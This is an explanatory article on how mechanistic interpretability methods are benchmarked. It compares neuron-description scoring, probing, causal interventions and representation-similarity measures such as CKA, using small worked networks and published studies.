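# Benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability: neuron-level, probing, causal-intervention and representation-similarity tests compared

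## What an interpretability benchmark tests, and what it uses as the correct answer

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Developers design the training process, but training sets the numbers inside the network, so they can know how a network learned without knowing what procedure it ended up with. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of finding that procedure into three steps: cutting the network into parts, proposing a function for each part, and checking the proposal. Checking is the weak step. According to the paper, researchers have often presented hypotheses as conclusions, and some convincing explanations later turned out to be false. An interpretability benchmark is a standard test for this step that gives competing methods of explanation the same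 network and data, then scores what they produce.

### Inside a transformer language model

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a good model puts most of its probability on "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and have studied it more closely than almost any other.

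Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the computation. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to each of them:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $f_i^{l}$ is the contribution of its feed-forward block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights for that token and every earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors. In the IOI sentence, a head at the last position can copy the name "Mary" from the beginning. The feed-forward block processes each position separately.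 It multiplies the vector by a matrix that usually makes it much longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. After the last layer, one more matrix and a normalising step turn the final token's vector into next-token probabilities. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used heavily in interpretability research, has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads.

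A network's activations are the numbers its parts produce on a given input. A component is any part a researcher singles out for study, such as a head, a layer, or a direction in a layer's activations. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Early researchers tried to explain networks by writing down what each neuron responds to, but they found that one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

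Researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction spread over many neurons. For example, on the token "dog", a model may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" (Rai and colleagues). The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent far more features than their activation vectors have dimensions. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular, and their overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, each neuron takes part in many features, which would explain why neurons are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account of both ideas, but also cites recent work that found the neurons of the feed-forward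 block more readable than this account would suggest. The usual tool for recovering features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

Features and neurons describe what a network represents, and a circuit describes how the network uses those representations. A circuit is a set of components and connections claimed to carry out some behaviour.

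### Scoring a model and scoring a method

An interpretability benchmark scores a method for explaining a model. Most other AI benchmarks score the model's abilities by posing questions, comparing its outputs with reference answers and reporting the share correct.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), reports both the accuracy of language models and the scores of interpretability methods. One table gives the accuracy of four models. GPT-2 small gets 92% of IOI sentences right, 6% of simple four-choice questions and none of the additions, while Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger model, gets 96% of the additions. These figures help determine which models to study on each task, because there is little point in searching for the addition mechanism of a model that cannot add. The public leaderboards rank methods, so a poor result there reflects on the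 method, however capable the model is.

MIB also illustrates the four parts of a benchmark of this second kind: a target model to explain, a dataset that brings out the behaviour, a method under test and a score. MIB's data are IOI sentences, two-digit arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each item is paired with fixed counterfactual inputs, which are versions changed so that, for instance, the correct answer is different. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition run on MIB, describes the scoring. In one track, entrants upload circuits of several sizes, or importance scores for each component, and the organisers measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour. In the other, entrants name a place in the network and a way of transforming the activations there to isolate a concept, and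 the organisers alter the concept and check whether the output changes as it should.

A benchmark also needs a baseline and a held-out set, which are easy to leave out, and omitting them has caused problems. A baseline is a simple alternative that the method has to beat, such as random directions or the plain neurons. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent faults. MIB's best-known result, that SAE features did no better than neurons at locating concepts, depends on having the neuron baseline. A held-out set is data that the method's designers never see. MIB keeps a private test set whose IOI sentences use names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data, so tuning a method to the public names does not improve its private test score.

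### Three substitutes for the true mechanism

An arithmetic benchmark has an answer key, which gives 38 as the answer to 13 plus 25. The equivalent for an explanation method would be a list of what each part of the target network really does, and nobody has such a list for the trained networks people care about. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that this also makes it hard to trust a procedure for checking circuits, because testing whether it can tell true circuits from false ones requires circuits already known to be true. Benchmark designers therefore use a substitute for ground truth.

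One substitute is a network, or a set of artificial activations, that researchers build with known contents. They can compile a small program into a network's weights, or train a network to follow a chosen circuit, and then measure how much of the planted mechanism a method finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drew 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each artificial activation from about 20 of them, and trained SAEs whose dictionary size and number of active features matched the truth. Three common SAE designs explained 67 to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. A fourth design recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data, so the problem was solvable. In a real language model, where the true features are unknown, researchers could have measured only the variance explained, and the three failed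 designs would have looked moderately successful.

Testing a method on a planted mechanism shows whether it can recover that sort of mechanism from that sort of network. The result may not hold for a network trained in the ordinary way. Gupta and colleagues note that compiled networks have mostly zero weights and no superposition. Their own trained networks have more natural weights, but each performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition either. Failures are more likely than successes to carry over to ordinary networks, at least when the artificial data satisfy the method's own assumptions, as they did in the SAE experiment, because a method that fails under conditions made to suit it is unlikely to do better under harder ones. Researchers are also making artificial data more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate large datasets whose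 features correlate and form hierarchies, and they find several of the faults that SAEs show on real language models, including good reconstruction with poor features. Such data can also be used to test the other substitutes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses them to check whether the scores in common use rise and fall with an SAE's true quality.

The second substitute is the measured effect of an intervention. In Sharkey and colleagues' example of activation patching, researchers run a model on "the capital of France is" but replace one component's activation with the value it takes on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. This works on any network, including those in practical use, and it establishes that the component affects the output for those inputs and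 that replacement. The patch cannot reveal components that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that determine that the answer should be a city. A change in output also doesn't identify the component's job. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance from causal role for this reason. They also note that when researchers disable an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect mixes the head's contribution with the network's response to losing it.

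A deeper problem with using intervention effects as the correct answer is that several different explanations can score perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and two different algorithms both passed the causal tests perfectly, each at more than one location in the network.

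It can certify something weaker. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims about a mechanism a finite number of interventions can settle. Let $D^*$ be the information, per intervention, that separates the network's actual mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false, and let $\alpha$ be the tolerated probability of error. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data will certify the claim. Otherwise a procedure that is sure to reach a verdict needs, on average, at least

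$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the numerator is about 3, so a claim with $D^* = 0.01$ costs at least 300. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 circuit claims they audited. This does not contradict Méloux and colleagues. A typical claim in their theory is that some set of at most $k$ components carries the answer, and that stays true however many other sets would do as well. Anyone who announces *the* circuit for a behaviour is claiming more.

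The third substitute, and the easiest to obtain, is agreement with outputs or with human labels. A description of a neuron scores well if it predicts when the neuron fires, a classifier reading activations scores well if it matches the labels people gave the text, and a proposed circuit scores well if it resembles one that experts published. Such agreement shows that an explanation predicts something, or that some information is present in the activations, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, yet the smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in 10 of the networks, three units in 19 and four units in one. They also constructed two systems with different internal organisation whose inputs and outputs match exactly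 at a chosen delay, so $D^*$ is zero for anyone who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay.

Human judgement is also fallible because people find meaning easily. Sharkey and colleagues cite experiments in which arbitrary directions in a network's activations received plausible explanations, and others in which annotators interpreted the same direction quite differently depending on which texts they saw. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reports that SAEs yield plausible interpretations even of untrained networks, which have learned nothing to interpret. Published circuits should also be treated with caution because they are human hypotheses. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses them as reference points and measures their behaviour alongside that of new candidates, without assuming that the published circuits are better. *Pando* (2026) keeps prediction as the criterion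 but makes it harder to satisfy. Its target models follow a known decision tree, and a method earns credit only if it predicts held-out behaviour better than is possible by querying the model from outside.

### The four families of test

Neuron-level tests score a description of what makes a neuron or a learned feature respond. Reading neurons one by one became common between 2014 and 2017, and in 2022 and 2023 researchers began scoring written descriptions by how well they predict activations. Probing tests train a small classifier, the probe, to read a property such as part of speech from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Barez and colleagues say probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. Causal-intervention tests change activations during a run and measure the effect on the output, and their use spread between 2020 and 2023. Representation-similarity tests give a single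 number for how alike two sets of activations are on the same inputs. Neuroscientists were comparing patterns of brain activity this way by 2008, and machine-learning researchers adopted the idea in the late 2010s.

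## Choosing the question: one small network scored in four ways

The four families of benchmarks give different results even on a network with two inputs and two hidden units, which is small enough to work through by hand. Network A receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, and copies them into its hidden layer, $h = (a, b)$. Its output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, with weight 1 on unit 1 and weight 0 on unit 2, so the output is always $a$. Unit 2 holds $b$ exactly, but $b$ never affects the output.

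Two other networks serve for comparison. Network B computes the same function as A but has only one hidden unit, which stores $a$. Network C has the same hidden layer as A but takes its output from unit 2, so it returns $b$.

| Input $(a, b)$ | Hidden layer of A and C | Hidden layer of B | Output of A and B | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
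| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Describing a unit and reading out a bit

For unit 2 of network A, the description "fires when $b = 1$" is right on all four inputs, so its precision (the share of predicted firings that occur) and its recall (the share of actual firings that it predicts) are both 1. The description "always fires" has a precision of only 0.5.

That perfect score is informative only because the test includes all four inputs. On (0, 0) and (1, 1) alone, "fires when $a = 1$" would also score perfectly, since $a$ and $b$ never differ there. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe the same problem in a translation model. Suppose that in the data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron controls whether the model picks the Spanish masculine article. The neuron might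 respond to profession or to gender, and only a response to profession would suggest that the model is biased. For unit 2, adding the input (0, 1) is enough to tell the two explanations apart. Natural text has too many combinations of properties to list, so the score there depends on which texts the tester chose.

A probe for $b$ takes the whole hidden layer as input. A linear probe with a weight of 0 on unit 1, a weight of 1 on unit 2 and a threshold of one half has 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It doesn't matter which unit holds the bit. If the hidden layer were $(a + b, a - b)$, a probe could still recover $b$ by subtracting the second unit from the first and halving the result, although the description "fires when $b = 1$" would fit neither unit.

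Guessing is a weak baseline here because a probe can fit almost any labeling of four inputs. Researchers often add a control task, in which they train the same probe on random labels, and report selectivity, the real accuracy minus the control accuracy. There are 16 ways to label four inputs with 0s and 1s. A linear probe on A's hidden layer can reproduce 14 of them exactly and gets three of the four inputs right on the other two (exclusive-or and its opposite). The average control accuracy is therefore about 97%, so selectivity is only about 3 points even though the bit is plainly present in the hidden layer.

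Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, probed BERT, an early transformer language model, for relations between quantifiers and between negations. The probes had near-zero selectivity because there were so few such word pairs that a probe could memorise a random label for each. A low selectivity score can therefore result from a small set of items, not just from missing information.

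Neither the description nor the probe tests whether the network uses $b$. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes between a neuron encoding a concept and the network using it. Checking whether the neuron fires on the right strings can show that it encodes the concept, but showing that the network uses the concept requires an intervention.

When a probe finds the values a researcher expected, it is easy to miss that the network doesn't use them. Geiger and colleagues construct a network that adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. One hidden unit holds $i + j$, a second holds $k$, and a third holds the full sum. Only the third has a nonzero outgoing weight. A researcher who suspected that the network adds $i$ and $j$ and then adds $k$ would find both values with perfect accuracy, but the hypothesis would still be wrong because neither of those units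 affects the output.

### Changing the hidden layer

An intervention directly tests whether the network uses a unit. We run network A on a base input, replace one hidden unit's value with the value it takes on a source input, and record the output. There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Replacing unit 2 leaves the output unchanged in all 16, while replacing unit 1 changes it only in the eight pairs where the source has the other value of $a$. A researcher testing unit 1 will therefore measure an effect half the time if they draw source inputs at random, and every time if they always choose a source with the other value of $a$.

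The swaps show that the output depends on unit 1 and not on unit 2, but they can't show that unit 2 holds $b$. Swapping a unit with a zero outgoing weight doesn't change the output, whether the unit holds $b$, a constant or noise. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to find what information a representation contains, then remove or change that information and see whether later computation changes as expected.

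A null result can also come from swapping the wrong thing. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network that returns "true" only when both of its input bits are 1. Its hidden layer holds the two bits rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes them. The network adds the two units, subtracts 1.8 and returns "true" if the result is positive. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If unit 1 held the first bit, copying its value from the source into the base would change the answer to "true". The copy raises unit 1 from −0.34 to 0.60 and the result from −1.2 to −0.26, which is still negative, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees puts each bit on its own axis, and swaps along those axes work in every case. Distributed alignment search (DAS),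 which the paper introduces, learns such a rotation from data.

Searching for a direction brings the opposite risk, a swap that works although the network doesn't use the information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out how this happens. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the base activation to

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

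We can add to network A a third hidden unit that is 0 on every input and has an outgoing weight of 2. The network's outputs stay the same, and swapping unit 2 alone or unit 3 alone still has no effect. But patching along $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction halfway between the two units, can change the output. With (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, the patch adds one half to each of units 2 and 3. Unit 3's outgoing weight of 2 then raises the output from 0 to 1, as if the network had been using $b$. The direction correlates with $b$ because of unit 2, but it affects the output only through unit 3, which is inactive in normal operation.

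Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a language model performing indirect object identification, in a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing to the published circuit. They used DAS, which searches for directions that have the desired effect when patched, so it can select a dormant pathway as readily as one the model uses.

### Comparing hidden layers

A common measure of representation similarity is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ hold one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ hold the other's on the same inputs. Subtract each column's mean, then compute

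$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating a hidden layer or multiplying all of it by one constant doesn't change the score.

For network A, the centred columns are $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for $a$ and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for $b$. They are perpendicular and have length 1, so $X^\top X$ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with norm $\sqrt{2}$. Network B has only the column for $a$, which gives $Y^\top Y = 1$ and $Y^\top X = (1, 0)$. The CKA of A and B is therefore $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, although the two networks compute the same function.

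Tripling the scale of A's unused unit changes no output, but $X^\top X$ now has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, its norm is $\sqrt{82}$, and CKA falls to $1/\sqrt{82}$, about 0.11. With a scale factor of $s$, the score is $1/\sqrt{1 + s^4}$, which approaches zero as $s$ grows. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains that CKA compares the main directions of variation in the two sets of activations and weights them by their share of the variance. After the tripling, the unused unit accounts for nine tenths of A's variance. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that moving the activation of a single input can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero, without making the classes any harder to separate.

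These scores also need to be compared with chance. Shuffling the rows of $Y$, so that B's activations no longer belong to the same inputs as A's, still gives an average CKA of 0.47, so 0.71 is less impressive than it looks. With the tripled unit, the shuffled average is 0.37 and the true pairing scores only 0.11, which is worse than chance. A sample of four inputs is an extreme case, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the standard estimate can be too high on any finite sample, and describes a corrected version in which a score near zero means no more agreement than chance.

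The sensitivity to scale is deliberate. Kornblith and colleagues showed that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many units as inputs. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points share their largest directions of variation, so scale is informative. A measure based on canonical correlation, by contrast, ignores scale and gives A and B a perfect 1.

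Network C shows the reverse error. Its hidden layer is identical to A's, so their CKA is 1, yet their outputs differ on (0, 1) and (1, 0), half of all inputs. CKA's formula doesn't include the outgoing weights, so it can't detect the difference. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes that a similarity measure should respond to changes that matter and be unaffected by those that don't. If the output is what matters, CKA does badly on both counts here.

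The result depends mostly on that condition. In *RESI*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) point out that there is no general ground truth for how similar two networks are. Some of their tests judge similarity by the networks' predictions. By that standard, CKA ranks these pairs backwards, because it places A closer to C than to B. Other tests group networks by how the researchers built or trained them. If the standard is what the hidden layer stores, A and C belong together and CKA is right.

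The same can happen beyond the two-bit example. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) characterise every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network and prove that almost arbitrary hidden representations can produce the same function. A's unit 2 matches one of their constructions for nonlinear networks, a "nuisance neuron" with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. They also altered a network trained on handwritten digits so that its hidden activations on 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted labels on the training set stayed the same.

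Training may not produce a network as wasteful as network A, though. Braun and colleagues also prove that, in their linear setting, the solutions most robust to small random errors in the weights all share one pattern of similarity between inputs, which the training data determine. Network A lacks this robustness, because any nonzero outgoing weight on unit 2 would let $b$ affect the output. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with no spare units. They prove that if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers, the individual units at the earlier layer must match one for one, up to scale. They argue that the choice of similarity measure matters little under such conditions. Network A has a spare unit and a very easy task, so it shows that the tests can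 disagree, but not how often they do in trained networks.

### Which test suits which question

A single claim about a network often contains several of these questions. "This neuron makes the model answer in French" is a claim about both what the neuron responds to and how it affects the output. A description score supports the first part, but only an intervention supports the second. Finding out whether a model has retained a user's postcode requires a probe, because the model could store the postcode without it affecting the output. A researcher comparing two networks has to decide first whether to compare what they store or what they do. CKA compares what they store, and comparing outputs is a simpler way to test whether they behave alike.

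| Question | Evidence | Usual baseline | Main false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this unit respond to? | A description predicts when the unit fires | Descriptions of random directions or of other units | The test inputs never separate the description from a rival |
| Is this information present? | A probe recovers it from activations | The same probe trained on random labels | Readable information passes for information that the network uses |
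| Is it used? | Changing it changes the output as predicted | The same change to a random component or direction | The patch activates a dormant pathway |
| Are these two networks alike? | Their activations vary together across the same inputs | The score after shuffling the inputs | Identical hidden layers feed different outputs |

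## Scoring explanations of single neurons

To score a description of a neuron, researchers check how well someone could predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a large set of inputs and record the neuron's activation on each.
2. Choose a few of these inputs, mostly ones on which the neuron fires strongly, and show them to an explainer, which may be a person or a language model.
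3. Have the explainer write a description, such as "color-related words".
4. Give the description to a second person or model, who predicts the neuron's activations on new inputs without seeing the real ones.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

The inputs in step 4 have to be new because otherwise a description that only listed the examples from step 2 would score well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) requires this of any evaluation.

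### Network Dissection and simulation scoring

Network Dissection, a 2017 method for vision networks, uses a fixed list of concepts and needs no written descriptions. Its dataset consists of images in which people marked the pixels belonging to each concept. The method scores each pairing of a neuron and a concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels where the neuron is highly active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. A neuron can only receive a label that is already in the dataset, so a neuron that responds to an unmarked concept would look meaningless.

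In 2023 OpenAI researchers replaced the fixed list with a language model. GPT-4 wrote a description for each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Then GPT-4, given only the description and some text, simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on every token. The score was the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $c_i$ over $n$ tokens:

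$$s = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the averages, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviations. A score of 1 means the simulated and real activations have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of these descriptions. For each one, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence, to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether that text fitted the description. Precision averaged 0.64, recall averaged 0.50, and F1, their harmonic mean, averaged 0.56.

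Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain information about their neurons. They also covered some text that the neurons didn't respond to and missed some that they did. One neuron, described as responding to "days of the week", fired on a Wednesday in one sentence but not on a Thursday in another, and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among the 300, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help identify the more accurate descriptions. But all 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow band can be weak even if the score separates good descriptions from bad ones over its full range.

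Huang and colleagues trace the gap to the text used for scoring. OpenAI computed each score on ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001", which is unlikely in a large corpus. The description will therefore usually get a perfect simulation score, even though its precision on a balanced test is one half.

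The audit was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. Under this rule, a neuron with one clear use would lose recall if it also activated faintly on other text. Whether those faint activations should count came into dispute in 2026.

### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which scoring formulas can detect a wrong description. They reviewed 19 evaluation methods and rewrote nearly all of them in a common form, which they call NeuronEval. Each method compares two lists of numbers, the neuron's activation on every input and how strongly the described concept is present in that input. The methods differ in the formula, the source of the concept labels, the dataset, and whether they compare whole inputs, tokens or pixels.

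In one of the most common evaluations, people look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, because it leaves out images that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs, always with the same strength. One description covers those 100 inputs and 100 others, so it is too general. Another covers only 50 of the 100, so it is too specific.

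| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| The 100 and 100 others | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 99% | 0.70 |
| Only 50 of the 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 99.5% | 0.71 |

The too-general description has perfect recall, and the too-specific one has perfect precision. F1, IoU and correlation penalise both. Accuracy hardly changes, because most of it comes from the 9,800 or more inputs where the description correctly predicts that the neuron won't fire. A description that predicted no firing on any input would also be 99% accurate.

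Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two faults into tests. The Missing Labels test randomly deletes half of a neuron's correct positive labels, to imitate a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too general. The score should fall in both cases. The team ran the tests on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and on units from eight real settings in vision and language. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons in every test.

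Of 18 metrics, five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines precision and recall over all firing thresholds. Recall never fell when extra labels were added. Precision fell for only 46% of real units when labels were removed, and the difference in average activation between inputs with and without the concept also failed this label-removal test. Accuracy and rank correlation, which compares only the order of the activations, failed both tests. Results for two other metrics were inconclusive.

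Rarity explains most of the failures. Doubling the number of positive labels for a perfectly described neuron lowers accuracy by the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. If it fires on one input in 100, accuracy drops by 0.01, which is enough to detect the error. If it fires on one in 10,000, accuracy drops by 0.0001, far below the threshold. Every metric except recall passed the Extra Labels test on concepts present in more than a tenth of the inputs. Many language-model neurons fire much less often than that, and SAE features are designed to.

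Correlation passes the test with uniform sampling but fails with OpenAI's sampling scheme. When labels were added, correlation computed on uniformly sampled inputs fell for 99.9% of real units. It fell for only 60% when half of the sample came from the strongest activations. In the 10,000-input example, five random inputs include one of the 100 false matches only about one time in 20, so they usually don't expose the too-general description. The five strongest inputs would expose the too-specific description about 97% of the time if the inputs it misses are spread evenly among the strong firings.

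Generating test inputs from the description has the opposite bias. If a language model writes sentences about dogs to test the description "dogs", nearly all of them may activate the neuron, but the test can miss other inputs that also activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues find that these tests favour descriptions that are too specific. The audit of GPT-2 XL avoided this by combining generated sentences with a corpus search for real activations.

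A metric can pass both tests and still be a poor choice, so the same paper also compared metrics on neurons whose function is known, mainly neurons in the final layer of a classifier, where each one stands for one class. A good metric should rank each neuron's correct label above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and F1 0.81. Precision scored 0.80, almost the same as F1, although it fails the Missing Labels test. Probably most of the wrong labels here were quite different concepts, which a biased metric can reject easily, though it is less reliable on near misses.

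### Explainers tested on known functions

Besides scoring individual descriptions, developers want to know how good an explainer is at writing them. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions with known definitions. An explainer can run a function on any input and see the output, but cannot see the code. It must then describe the function in words, in a program, or both.

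The numeric functions include lines, sine waves and absolute values. Some have added noise, and some return random values on part of their range. Others are small neural networks that approximate the original function. The string functions reverse words, replace letters or combine several such steps. The benchmark also has artificial "neurons". For each one, the language model Vicuna-13B rates how strongly an input is associated with a hidden concept. If the concept is "plants and botany", "garden" and "tree" should get high values and "car" a low one. Human-chosen examples of the right concept averaged 0.85 and examples of other concepts 0.08, so the artificial neurons behave roughly as intended. Sixty of them respond to either of two concepts, to imitate polysemantic neurons.

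The scoring depends on the kind of answer. For numeric functions, Schwettmann and colleagues run the explainer's program $g$ alongside the true function $f$ and accept it if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

for $x$ between −128 and 128. A program for a string function has to match the true output exactly on test inputs. To score a description in words, a language model reads it and picks which of three input-output pairs came from the function described.

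The best explainer was an agent built on a language model, which proposed hypotheses, chose its own test inputs and revised its description based on the results. It did better than explainers that received a fixed set of examples, but failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The explainers typically found the general pattern but missed local exceptions.

The numeric score can also overlook exceptions. For example, if the function $f(x) = x$ is altered to return values near 0 for $x$ between 40 and 60, an explainer that answers "$f(x) = x$" misses the exception, but its normalised error is only about 0.04, well within the limit. FIND therefore needs its separate question, for which the explainer must identify any region where the function behaves differently. The word-based test has the same weakness. "Country to capital city" is enough to pick out the pair "Germany, Berlin" even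 if the real function gives no answer for countries in Asia.

FIND gives access only to inputs and outputs, so an explainer could do well on it without being able to work out how a neuron's activation arises or what later layers do with it. But FIND's interactive approach has become practical on real models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use agents that run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and write descriptions of them based on the results.

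A judge model given one of these descriptions can tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents can also use a description to write text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Both results are much stronger than those for descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on 100 texts in 10,000, a description with a 5% error rate on both kinds of text would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 and wrongly pick out 495 of the rest, giving a precision of 16%. Text that nearly fits the description would be a harder test because it would expose descriptions that are too general.

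### Intervening on the neuron

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses these neurons for the concepts described. For a neuron described as responding to years, the task might be to complete "The year after 2023 is". They would run the model on this prompt with the neuron set to the value it takes when another word, such as "college", replaces the year. If the model depends on that neuron to recognise a year, it should stop answering "2024". They chose tasks that the model performs perfectly, so that ordinary errors would not look like effects of the intervention.

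They found little or no effect, even though these neurons had some of the highest-scoring descriptions in GPT-2 XL. This is most likely because the model spreads such information over many neurons and doesn't depend on any one of them. A probe that combined 16 neurons with similar descriptions reached an F1 of 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer still reached 0.69. The null result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that one neuron alone controls the concept, but only weak evidence against the claim that it contributes.

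To detect partial contributions, Tigges and colleagues switch a neuron off and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Then they put back activations simulated from the neuron's description and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Where the neuron is highly active, the simulated activations repair 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Errors in the description count in proportion to their effect on the model. The test still doesn't establish what the network uses the neuron for, because accurate simulated activations would repair the damage whatever that use was.

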